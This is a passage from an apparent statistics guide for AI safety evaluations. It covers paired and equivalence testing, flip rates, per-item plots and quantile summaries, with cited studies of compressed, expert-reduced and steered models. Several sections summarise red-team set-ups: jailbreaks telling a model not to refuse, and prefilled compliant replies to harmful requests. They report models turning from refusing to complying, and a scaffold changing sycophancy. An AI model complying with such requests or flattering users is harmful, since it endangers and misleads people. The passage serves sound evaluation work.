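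Without pairing, it would be weaker still. If scores within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5 in each round, the standard error of the change would be 6.5 points. Differences are often less correlated than scores because subtraction removes whatever makes a scenario hard both before and after training. But they remain correlated if training works on some topics and fails on others.

The ordinary McNemar test treats all 40 flips as independent, so it overstates the statistical significance here. The team could instead apply the wild cluster bootstrap to the paired differences, with each scenario as a cluster.

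In *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), eight models answer 500 three-turn conversations with users who intend to treat a serious illness themselves. The bootstrap resamples whole scenarios, keeping all models' answers at every turn together, which preserves the pairing between models and between turns. Following the same conversations through all three turns also gave a transition table. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first response, 1,789 had an unsafe response later.

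### Why pairing helps

The gain from pairing comes from the last term of this formula:

Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 Cov(after, before)

The covariance is positive if the same prompts tend to be unsafe in both rounds. In the invented example, 7% of prompts were unsafe both times. If the two rounds were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.20 × 0.14, or 2.8%. The covariance is the difference, 0.042, so the variance of the change is 0.120 + 0.160 − 0.084 = 0.196, as before. The correlation is 0.30. When the two scores have about the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the change by a share equal to their correlation, here about 30%.

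As Miller notes, chance variation in one round is independent of chance variation in the other, so only differences in the items' true rates contribute to the covariance. Pairing therefore doesn't reduce the standard error for the erratic model, which has the same rate on every item. A blind-spot model that training left unchanged would give identical verdicts in both rounds, and its paired standard error would be zero. Pairing can also increase the standard error, as in the last row of the table of splits, where 28 new failures replace all the old ones. The larger standard error is then correct, because the unpaired formula wrongly assumes that the covariance is zero.

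Wang found that when two models are compared, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. This implies a correlation of about one half between the two models' scores. The correlation could well be lower in a safety experiment, particularly if the intervention changes which requests a model refuses.

### How many prompts are enough?

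The power of a test is its chance of detecting a change of a given size. Miller's formula gives the number of independent items, n, needed for a chosen power:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the change to detect. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. ω² is the variance of the change in the items' true rates. σ²_A and σ²_B are the within-item variances under the two conditions, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item.

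With one run per prompt, the middle bracket is the variance of the paired differences. The invented team would need 7.85 × 0.196 / 0.06², or about 430 independent prompts, to detect a change of 6 points. With 200 independent prompts, the team had about a 48% chance of detecting that change. With a design effect of 2, it would need about 860 prompts, or 172 scenarios with five wordings each.

Running each prompt more times can reduce the number of new prompts needed. When the team reran the trained model, the within-item variance was 0.05. If it was also 0.05 before training, ω² is 0.196 − (0.05 + 0.05), or about 0.096.

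| Runs per prompt in each round | Prompts needed | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 860 |
| 2 | 320 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Unlimited | 210 | – |

Extra runs are therefore an expensive substitute unless new prompts are hard to write.

The saving is larger when more of the variation is chance. Miller considers a test with 198 questions, a within-item variance of 1/6 for each model, and an ω² of 1/9. Going from one run per question to ten cuts the smallest difference that the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Miller attributes the 1/9 to a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but the covariance formula gives 1/12 at that correlation. The two figures would then be 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

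Wang made a similar comparison for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work well together because they remove different parts of the variance. These thresholds are for the observed difference. The true difference would have to be about 1.4 times the threshold to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

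Wang's two versions of a coding model differed by 1.7 paired standard errors on SWE-bench Verified, which is a doubtful difference. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised this to 3.5, which is a clear one.

### "No significant loss of safety"

Suppose the invented team now compresses its trained model to run on phones and tests it again on the 200 prompts. Twelve prompts go from safe to unsafe and ten go the other way, so the unsafe rate rises from 14% to 15%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.83. The team might report that compression caused no significant loss of safety.

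The lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the two versions are equally safe. The paired standard error is 2.3 points and the 95% interval runs from −3.6 to +5.6, so the data are also consistent with a rise from 14% to more than 19%. Testing fewer prompts would have made a significant result even less likely, so if "not significant" counted as "equally safe", a harmful change could pass as harmless because the test was too small.

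Unlike an ordinary significance test, equivalence testing presumes a change large enough to matter until the data rule it out. The tester first declares a margin, the largest change that would be negligible. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) traces to work by Schuirmann in the 1980s. One test checks whether the data rule out a fall as large as the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a rise that large. The tester can claim equivalence only if both are ruled out. With each test at the 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the change must lie entirely within the margin.

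The 90% interval for the compressed model runs from −2.9 to +4.9 points, so the model passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 2. No result with this flip rate could pass at 2 points on 200 prompts, because the interval extends 3.9 points to each side. If the true change were zero, the team would need about 2,400 independent prompts to have an 80% chance of passing at 2 points.

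Safety testers often care only about whether an intervention increases unsafe responses. They can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out an increase as large as the margin, which would require about 1,700 prompts here.

The tester has to choose the margin on grounds other than statistics. A margin of two percentage points may be tolerable when the unsafe rate is 14%, but it would allow a 1% rate to triple.

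The margin needs to be declared in advance because any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed and calls these margins exclusion bounds. An exclusion bound rules out effects larger than the bound, but it doesn't show that smaller effects are negligible.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a margin of 2 points before running about 60,000 safety evaluations of six models. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps or calls. Two of the scaffolds each reduced safety by 0.8 points on average. Both reductions were statistically significant but within the margin, which is possible because a large enough test can detect a difference too small to matter.

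Even when a scaffold leaves average safety about the same, it can change the safety of individual models. The third scaffold reduced average safety by 7.3 points, but its effects varied widely between models. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, it lowered the safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points.

A tester also needs to keep the item identifiers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 items but based an equivalence claim about reasoning performance on three run-level averages per condition. The researchers had saved each condition's results without linking them by item across conditions, so they could not run a paired test.

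### Singh's audit of compressed models

Claims of equivalence are especially common for compressed models. The usual compression method is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. Publishers often support claims of "negligible degradation" with a small difference in average accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, August 2026) examines what such differences leave out. Its benchmarks measure capability, but the statistical problem is the same for a safety score.

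Singh first collected public item-level results for compressed models and their originals, which ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each of the 1,707 cells in the analysis compares one pair of models on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 cells, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different items right. In the most extreme of these, a third of the 198 items flipped, half in each direction.

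Better compression reduced both flips and net change. The median flip rate was 13.7% among community-made compressions of 2023-era models and 4.8% among newer releases from one vendor. The ratio of flips to net change was 5.2 in both groups.

However, the ratio partly reflects the size of the tests. If 12% of items flip in random directions, the net change will average about 2.0 points on 200 items, a ratio of 6, but only 0.9 points on 1,000 items, a ratio of 14. Many of Singh's cells are small. The factor of five therefore describes the public record well, but it is not a constant that would apply to other tests.

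Singh then tested for equivalence using TOST with a margin of 2 points. Only 4.9% of the older cells and 17.2% of the newer ones passed. McNemar's test showed a significant difference in 26.5% of the older cells and 6.1% of the newer ones. The tests were too small to show either a difference or equivalence in most cells of both groups (69% of the older and 78% of the newer).

The number of items needed depends on the flip rate and not on how hard the benchmark is.

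| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Items needed, paired | Items needed, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 |
| All cells | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 |

Singh gives these numbers for 80% power when the true difference is zero. They are right for a one-sided non-inferiority test, but in TOST the estimate has to clear both limits, so an unchanged model would pass only about 60% of the time. For 80% power, the numbers should be almost 40% higher, or about 2,570 for all cells together. Halving the margin quadruples them.

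#### The published claims

In the second part of the study, Singh audited equivalence claims published in research papers, model cards and vendors' documents, using rules fixed in advance. Of the 17 claims found, 16 met the rules. None of the 16 sources declared a numerical margin before testing. Ten gave no number with the claim, only words such as "negligible". None released item-level results for the tasks in question, though three released them for other tasks.

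Singh could not assess five claims numerically, four of them because the source reported too little. For the other 11, Singh estimated the flip rate from similar cells and checked whether the test had enough items for a 2-point margin. Ten tests had enough, but the eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed an estimated 2,010. It would have had enough if the flip rate were slightly lower. The audit's main finding is that outsiders cannot check the claims. It does not show that published tests are generally too small, let alone that the claims are false.

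#### The experiment with seeds

Singh also compared GPTQ with a rival method, AWQ. Both use a sample of text, the calibration set, to decide how to round a model's parameters. Singh compressed four models with each method, using five seeds to draw the calibration texts. Both methods got the same texts for each seed. Testing the four models on MMLU and GSM8K gave eight comparisons.

In five of the eight comparisons, which method did better depended on the seed. A developer who compressed the model once with each method could therefore have picked either one as better. Averages over the five seeds were much more stable. When Singh resampled the seeds and items, the order of the averages changed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight comparisons.

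The two methods' averages were often close even though their answers differed. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, GPTQ scored 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, yet 9.1% of items were right only with GPTQ and 8.5% only with AWQ. The test's 1,000 items were far too few to establish equivalence within 2 points. They were also too few to distinguish most of the GSM8K gaps from noise, so the MMLU results are the stronger evidence that the seed matters.

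Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the flip rate beside the net change.
4. Give the number of items beside the number required.
5. Release the item-level outputs.

The first four take hardly any extra work if the experiment has already saved its results by item. All five apply equally to a claim that a system prompt or a round of fine-tuning has left safety unchanged.

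Flips can also cancel out in refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compresses a model's working memory of the conversation instead of its parameters. Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of 520 harmful requests both before and after compression to 4 bits. After compression, it answered 10.6% of the requests it had previously refused (about 40), so it must have started refusing about 40 that it had previously answered.

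### Are the flips only noise?

A sceptic could reply that many of these flips mean nothing, since two runs of an unchanged model also differ. The comparison that answers this objection is the flip rate between two runs of the same model. If an item's true unsafe rate is x before the intervention and y after it, the chance of a flip between one run of each is:

x(1 − y) + y(1 − x) = x(1 − x) + y(1 − y) + (x − y)²

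The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the flip rates that plain reruns would give before and after the intervention. The last term is the squared change in the item's true rate. The excess over that average therefore measures how much the intervention changed the model's behaviour on individual items, in either direction.

For the invented team, 20% of the 200 prompts flipped between the rounds, and 10% flipped when the team reran the trained model. If 10% would also have flipped in a rerun of the original model, the excess is 10 percentage points. Training could have produced that excess by completely reversing the model's behaviour on 20 prompts and leaving the rest alone, or by making smaller changes on more prompts.

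*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for real mixture-of-experts models, which send each word fragment through a few of many subnetworks called experts. Using fewer experts makes such a model faster. The team gave Qwen1.5-MoE 472 harmful requests inside a jailbreak that told it not to refuse. With three experts instead of four, 101 responses changed from safe to harmful. The share of harmful responses rose by 18.4 percentage points, which implies that about 14 changed from harmful to safe. Two runs of the original model differed on only 20 responses, nine in one direction and 11 in the other, so noise cannot explain the change. Accuracy tests would not have revealed it, because the model's MMLU score fell by less than 2 points.

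The proposed repair uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight word fragments of the response. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran a non-inferiority test on 889 new requests, which a repaired model passed if the data ruled out a rise of 3 points or more in its rate of harmful responses. Two of the three models passed. The third, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, failed because the data could not rule out a rise of 3 points, although the measured rise was only 2.6.

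In other cases the number of flips is hardly above the noise. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave small chat models 562 harmful requests and supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. The table gives the share of requests on which two randomly sampled runs disagreed.

| Model | Two runs of the original | Original against 4-bit version |
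|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9% | 19.4% |

Neither increase is statistically significant. By this measure alone, the 4-bit versions could pass for further samples of the originals.

Kaya also ran the models without random sampling, so that rerunning the original gave identical text. The two models then had similar numbers of flips, but only Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful overall. For Qwen, 68 responses became harmful and 33 became safe, a net rise of 6.2 points that chance would rarely produce. For Llama-3.2-3B, 104 verdicts changed, 52 in each direction, and the model passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. But on a separate set of 400 jailbreak prompts with no supplied opening, the compressed Llama complied less often, with 54 flips towards safety and 13 away from it. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it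 had not become better at recognising harm.

Even when flips in one direction clearly outnumber flips in the other, a flip on a single prompt is weak evidence about that prompt. When the invented team reran its trained model without any further training, it got ten new failures, so many of the 14 prompts that became unsafe after training may also have flipped by chance. Before blaming the training, the team should run each of the 14 perhaps ten more times on both the old model and the new one, which takes 280 responses. It should leave the original two runs out of the comparison, because it chose these prompts for being safe in the run before training and unsafe in the run after it.

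## What do per-item plots show that a difference in averages hides?

A tester who runs an item ten times can plot a rate for it, instead of having only the yes or no that a single run gives. In this invented example, a team runs each of six items ten times before an intervention and ten times after it.

| Item | Unsafe before (of 10) | Unsafe after (of 10) | Change (points) | Average of the two rates |
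|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | −80 | 50% |
| B | 8 | 2 | −60 | 50% |
| C | 5 | 4 | −10 | 45% |
| D | 1 | 0 | −10 | 5% |
| E | 0 | 6 | +60 | 30% |
| F | 0 | 3 | +30 | 15% |
| All | 23 of 60 (38%) | 16 of 60 (27%) | −12 | |

The average unsafe rate falls from 38% to 27%. Items A and B together have 14 fewer unsafe responses, twice the net fall of seven across all items. Items E and F, which had no unsafe responses before, now account for nine of the 16.

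### Three ways to plot the items

In a scatter plot, each item is a point with its rate before the intervention on the horizontal axis and its rate after on the vertical axis. The two rates are equal along the diagonal, which is also drawn. Items below the diagonal became safer, and an item's vertical distance from it is the size of the change. Item A, at (90%, 10%), is far below the diagonal, and item E, at (0%, 60%), is far above it. If the axes show the share of safe responses instead, items above the diagonal are the ones that became safer, so it helps to label both sides.

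A sorted plot of paired differences has one bar per item, ordered from the largest fall to the largest rise. Here the bars are −80, −60, −10, −10, +30 and +60. A reader can count the items that got worse and see how much each one contributed to the average. But the plot leaves out the starting rates, so item C (from 5 to 4) looks the same as item D (from 1 to 0). Sorting can also make noise look like a pattern, because two rounds of runs on an unchanged model would give falls at one end and rises at the other. Drawing the sorted differences from such a rerun in grey behind the bars lets the reader compare the two.

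The third plot puts the difference on the vertical axis and the average of the two rates on the horizontal axis. It comes from medicine, where *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) used it to compare two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Seventeen people used both meters. The readings were mostly between 400 and 650 litres per minute, with a correlation of 0.94 and a mean difference of only 2.1 litres per minute. The plot of differences showed that the meters could disagree by up to 80 litres per minute on the same person, which was too much for clinical use, even though the points on a scatter plot lay close to the diagonal.

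A high correlation between items' rates before and after an intervention is equally poor evidence that little has changed, because the correlation would be exactly 1 even if the intervention halved every item's rate.

Bland and Altman add a horizontal line at the mean difference and two more, called the limits of agreement, 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. About 95% of the differences should fall between these limits if they follow a bell curve, but unsafe rates often don't. In the six-item example, the standard deviation is 53 points and the limits are −115 and +92, although no rate can fall by more than 100 points. For safety data, it is usually better to draw only the zero line and the mean. In *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, Gerke (2020) found seven proposals for what medical papers should report with this plot, also called the Tukey mean-difference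 plot.

Three kinds of intervention with the same average effect look quite different in these plots.

| Effect | Scatter | Sorted differences | Difference against average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate halves | Points on a straight line below the diagonal | Falls of gradually decreasing size, no rises | Points on a straight line that slopes down from zero |
| A few items improve a lot | Most points on the diagonal, a few far below it | A few long bars, then a flat stretch at zero | Most points on the zero line, a few far below it |
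| Gains and losses | Points far from the diagonal on both sides | Long bars at both ends | Points far from zero on both sides |

The first row describes a proportional gain because items can rarely all improve by the same number of points. An intervention can't lower an item's unsafe rate by 12 percentage points if that rate was only 5%.

A scatter plot is probably the best choice if a report has room for only one plot, because a reader can work out the other two from it. The sorted plot is easier to read when the main point is how many items got worse.

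### Making the points readable

With ten runs per round, a point can be in only 121 positions, and on a typical safety test most items are at or near (0%, 0%). A hundred points in the same position look like one, so the tester can make each dot's area proportional to the number of items there, print the number beside it, or move each point by a small random amount (jitter). The jitter should be less than half the distance between neighbouring positions so that readers can still tell where each point belongs.

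With only one run per round, every item falls on one of four points, so a plot of the invented team's 200 prompts would show nothing beyond the four counts in the two-by-two table. The team could still plot its 40 scenarios by the number of unsafe wordings out of five, before and after. The spread of those points would reflect differences between wordings as well as chance.

Colour can show which items belong together. If items E and F were two wordings of one scenario, they would be closer to one reversal than to two. Forty scenarios are too many to give each its own colour, but a tester can colour the points by topic or draw a thin line between wordings of the same scenario. If most of the points above the diagonal have the same colour, the developer has a specific topic to investigate.

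Each point is also uncertain. With ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 0–28% for an item with no unsafe responses, 11–60% for one with three and 31–83% for one with six. Error bars in both directions work for six items but would obscure the points in a plot of 200. For a plot that large, the tester can instead shade the area around the diagonal where an unchanged item would usually fall. With ten runs per round, the observed change for an unchanged item with a 50% rate has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 22 points, so the shading should extend about 44 points either way. For an item with a 10% rate, it should extend about 26 points.

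### Steering vectors

Research on steering vectors shows how much an average effect can hide. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a developer adds to one layer's activations while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. It requires no further training and almost no extra computation.

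Developers usually make a steering vector from questions that have two possible answers. For short-sightedness, a question might offer $10 now or $100 after a week. The developer records the model's activations once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the other answer, then subtracts the second set from the first. The steering vector is the average of these differences over many questions.

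Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how the effect of steering varies between inputs. They tested two chat models on 40 data sets, most of which cover a single trait each, such as a desire for power or a willingness to accept new goals. For each question, they measured the model's raw score (its logit) for the answer that matches the behaviour, minus its logit for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope is positive if steering works as intended on that question and negative if it does the opposite. In several data sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

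Plots of the slopes also showed that some data sets had a single broad peak, while others, including the one on short-sightedness, had two separate groups of questions. In some cases, one group moved the right way and the other the wrong way. Tan and colleagues then sorted the questions by whether the matching answer was labelled A or B and whether it was "Yes" or "No". This explained much of the variation in some data sets, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they made the vectors, but most of the variation in other data sets remained unexplained.

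Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, on 36 data sets of these kinds. They made steering vectors from seven types of prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer, and tested each vector on 500 questions per data set. All seven types shifted the average in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of the questions shifted the wrong way, depending on the type. For individual data sets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

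These shares also indicate how small the average effect is compared with its spread. If the shifts followed a bell curve, having 29% of them below zero would put the mean 0.55 standard deviations above zero, and having 43% below would put it 0.18 above. Reporting the standard deviation across questions beside the mean would have alerted readers to this spread, but only a plot would have shown the two separate groups.

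The logits come directly from the model's calculations, with no random choice of words, so the wrong-way shifts are not sampling noise. But a wrong-way shift may not change the answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4, which gives the matching answer a 98% chance against the other one. If steering lowers the difference to 3.5, the chance is still 97%, and the model will almost always answer as before. A shift of the same size from 0.2 to −0.3 would lower the chance from 55% to 43% and make the other answer more likely. Both shifts count equally towards the 29–43%, so that figure is not the share of questions on which steering made the model's answer worse. To find that share, a tester would have to count changed answers, preferably in free text as well as multiple-choice questions.

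In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, a 2026 study of steering strength, about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 shifted almost all of them, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off topic.

#### Predicting where steering fails

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a follow-up that appeared online in February 2026, reports two predictors of which behaviours resist steering. One is how closely the activation differences from individual questions point in the same direction as their average. The other is how clearly the activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along that direction. Data sets with higher values on either measure had larger average effects and fewer wrong-way shifts. In the six data sets where steering worked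 best, 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type, compared with about half in the six where it worked worst.

A steering vector is itself an average of differences, one for each item. When these differences point in various directions, they partly cancel and leave a short vector that represents few of the questions well. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable data sets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

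Braun also compared the seven prompt types question by question. Their average effects were strongly correlated across data sets, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with the others. Their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative. Two vectors with similar average performance can therefore differ in which questions they help and which they harm.

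These findings are correlations from one model and one steering method, all on multiple-choice questions. A developer could use the predictors to decide which behaviours to test more closely, but the predictors can't replace a per-item test of the steered model.

### Which reversals are real?

When the data are sampled responses instead of logits, some points will be above the diagonal by chance. For a single item, Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a change at least as large would be by chance. Item E had no unsafe responses in ten runs before the intervention and six in ten runs after it. If the intervention made no difference, any six of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the unsafe ones. There are 38,760 ways to choose six runs from 20, and 210 of them use only the later runs, so the probability that all six came after the intervention is 210 / 38,760, or 0.5%. Doubling this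 to include an equally extreme change in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.011.

For item F, the same calculation gives 120 / 1,140, or 10.5%, and a p-value of 0.21, so sampling noise could easily produce a change from 0 to 3. If the team ran item F ten more times in each round and the pattern continued, with no unsafe responses in 20 runs before and six in 20 after, the p-value would be 0.02.

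The evidence for some individual changes is stronger than the evidence for the average change. The average fell by 11.7 points. Even if we consider only these six items, chance variation in the runs gives that change a standard error of about 6.9 points and a 95% interval from about −25 to +2. Items A and E changed too much for chance to be a good explanation, but they moved in opposite directions.

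#### Correcting for the search

A tester who looks through many items for reversals will find some by chance. If all 200 of the invented team's prompts had a constant unsafe rate of 15%, about seven of them would go from no unsafe responses in ten runs to three or more in another ten. Jumps from zero to six or more are much rarer, with fewer than 0.3 expected among 200 unchanged prompts, whatever the constant rate.

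The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For six items, the threshold is 0.0083, and item E's p-value is slightly above it. For 200 items, the threshold is 0.00025, and an item that was never unsafe before would need at least nine unsafe responses out of ten afterwards to meet it.

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. To apply Benjamini–Hochberg, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 5% times its rank divided by the number of items. The tester then flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold.

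| Rank | Item | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (9 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 2 | E (0 to 6) | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 3 | B (8 to 2) | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 4 | F (0 to 3) | 0.21 | 0.033 |
| 5 | C (5 to 4) | 1 | 0.042 |
| 6 | D (1 to 0) | 1 | 0.050 |

The procedure flags A, E and B. But in a search of 200 prompts, it would flag a change from 0 to 6 only if at least 44 prompts had p-values that small.

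Testers can avoid most of this difficulty by collecting new runs of only the flagged items. If the search flags 12 of 200 prompts, running each flagged prompt 20 more times in both rounds takes 480 responses, compared with 8,000 for all 200. The tester also has to correct for only 12 tests.

#### Estimating how many items got worse

Sometimes a tester needs to know how many items got worse but not which ones. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, developed a method for this while comparing sizes of BERT, an early language model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a large version got 7% of items right that a medium-sized one got wrong, and the medium-sized one got 4.5% right that the large one got wrong. But two copies of the medium-sized model that differed only in their fine-tuning seed also disagreed on about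 8% of items, though their overall accuracy differed by 0.1 points. So the 4.5% could have been mostly noise.

To separate the two, they trained 50 models of each size, using ten pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each, and calculated how often each size got each item right. They then split the models into two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. Because both groups have the same mix of sizes, any difference between them on an item is due to chance.

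On 4.2% of items, the largest model's accuracy was at least 40 points below the smallest model's. In the mixed comparison, a gap that large occurred on 0.35% of items. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that the largest model was truly worse on at least about 4% of items, even though it was 10 points more accurate overall. This is a minimum because an item that did not get worse is at least as likely to show a drop of at least 40 points in the mixed comparison as in the real one.

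With ten pretrained models of each size, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could establish a share of 1.9%, and this method more than doubled that. With only two of each size, this method still found 1.9%, but Benjamini–Hochberg found none because two runs per condition can never produce a small p-value. Even the most extreme result has a one-in-six chance of occurring by luck.

A safety tester with ten runs per round can do the same by forming two groups, each with five earlier and five later runs. If 9% of prompts got worse by 50 points or more in the real comparison and 1% did in the mixed one, at least 8% truly got worse.

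Some reversals that remain after these checks come from faults in the test. Zhong and colleagues read a sample of items that the small models almost always got right and the large ones almost always got wrong. They considered the official answer wrong or debatable for 26% of these items, compared with 10% of other items. In a safety test, the equivalent fault is a judge that misclassifies the new model's responses because of their style, so someone should read the flagged responses before the developer retrains the model.

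### Items that seem to fix themselves

Suppose a model responds unsafely 20% of the time to each of 1,000 items. The first run gives about 200 unsafe responses. Running those 200 items again, without changing the model, would give about 160 safe responses (80%). A team that applied a useless intervention and retested only the 200 failures would therefore report that it had fixed 80% of them. If it had also retested the other 800 items, about 160 of them would have changed from safe to unsafe.

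This effect is called regression to the mean. An item fails partly because it has a high unsafe rate and partly because of bad luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next run. The share of failures that will look fixed in a plain rerun is the within-item variance divided by the average unsafe rate. This share is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%, for the erratic model and zero for the blind-spot model. For the invented team's trained model, it is 0.05 / 0.14, or 36%, which matches the ten of 28 unsafe prompts that became safe when the team reran the model.

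Regression to the mean is also why difference plots have the average, not the earlier rate, on the horizontal axis. If an item's first result was unusually high, the change from it will tend to be negative, so a plot of change against the earlier rate slopes downwards even when nothing has happened. Bland and Altman's *Comparing methods of measurement* (1995) shows that if the two sets of results have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the change and the first result is −√((1 − ρ) / 2). The two runs of the invented team's trained model have a correlation of 0.58, which gives −0.46. A reader who saw this trend might conclude that an intervention had worked best on the most dangerous prompts, even though there was no intervention.

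The choice of axis can reverse a trend. In 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the arm and one from the finger, the difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading, and +0.17 with the average of the two. Even plotting against the average can produce a false trend if one set of results is much noisier than the other, as could happen if a tester ran each item once before an intervention and ten times after it.

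A tester can avoid regression to the mean by selecting items on one set of runs and measuring the change on another. The invented team had 40 unsafe prompts before training, and 26 of them (65%) were safe afterwards. If the team reruns the original model and ten of the 40 are safe, the fair starting rate for these prompts is 75% unsafe, not 100%. Training then lowered the unsafe rate from 75% to 35%, a drop of 40 points rather than 65.

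## Which quantiles should stand beside the average?

A plot can show every item, but a table that compares 20 models has room for only two or three numbers per model. A quantile summary fills that space with cut points. The tester sorts the items from the lowest unsafe rate to the highest. The median is the rate halfway along the list, and the 90th percentile is the rate that nine-tenths of the items do not exceed. The mean of the worst tenth is the average rate of the items beyond that point. (Finance calls the same quantity expected shortfall.)

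Two invented models with 100 items each show how these numbers differ. The spread model has an unsafe rate of 0% on 25 items, 10% on 50 and 20% on 25. The concentrated model has a rate of 0% on 84 items, 25% on 8 and 100% on 8. For now, suppose the tester knows these rates exactly.

| Summary | Spread | Concentrated | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 10% | How many unsafe responses to expect in traffic like the test |
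| Median | 10% | 0% | Whether ordinary items have a problem |
| 90th percentile | 20% | 25% | Whether the model keeps most items below a limit |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 20% | 85% | Whether a few items need a targeted fix |
| At least one unsafe response in ten runs | 55% | 16% | Whether users can get an unsafe answer by repeating a request |

The median failure rate in a safety test is usually zero, so it is most informative when it is above zero. A median of 10% means that at least half the items fail 10% of the time or more, so a filter for a few topics won't solve the problem. The 90th percentile is easy to explain but does not depend on how bad the items above it are. A developer who required it to stay below 30% would approve both models, although one of them always fails on eight items. If there is room for only one number beside the mean, the mean of the worst tenth of items is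 usually a better choice than either.

These summaries don't settle which model is safer. The concentrated model is far worse by the mean of the worst tenth but far better by the last row. The summaries also all rank items by how often the model fails, not by how much harm a failure would do. An item about petty fraud with a failure rate of 90% ranks above one about nerve agents with a failure rate of 5%, so a tester may want separate summaries for the most dangerous topics.

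Readers can get all but the last row from one chart, the cumulative curve. Its height at each rate on the horizontal axis is the share of items with that rate or a lower one. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define the same curve for agents' success rates.

| Unsafe rate at or below | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% of items | 84% of items |
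| 10% | 75% | 84% |
| 20% | 100% | 84% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 90th percentile is the value at which the curve reaches a height of 90%. The area between the curve and the 100% line is the mean. The part of that area above the height of 90%, divided by 0.1, is the mean of the worst tenth. Because the two curves cross, no single summary can rank these models for every purpose.

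### Trimmed averages and performance profiles

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, have had to summarise uneven results for longer. They often test an algorithm on dozens of Atari video games and scale each score so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that a few games can dominate the mean. For example, two algorithms scored above 50 on a single game. The median can instead hide widespread failure, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

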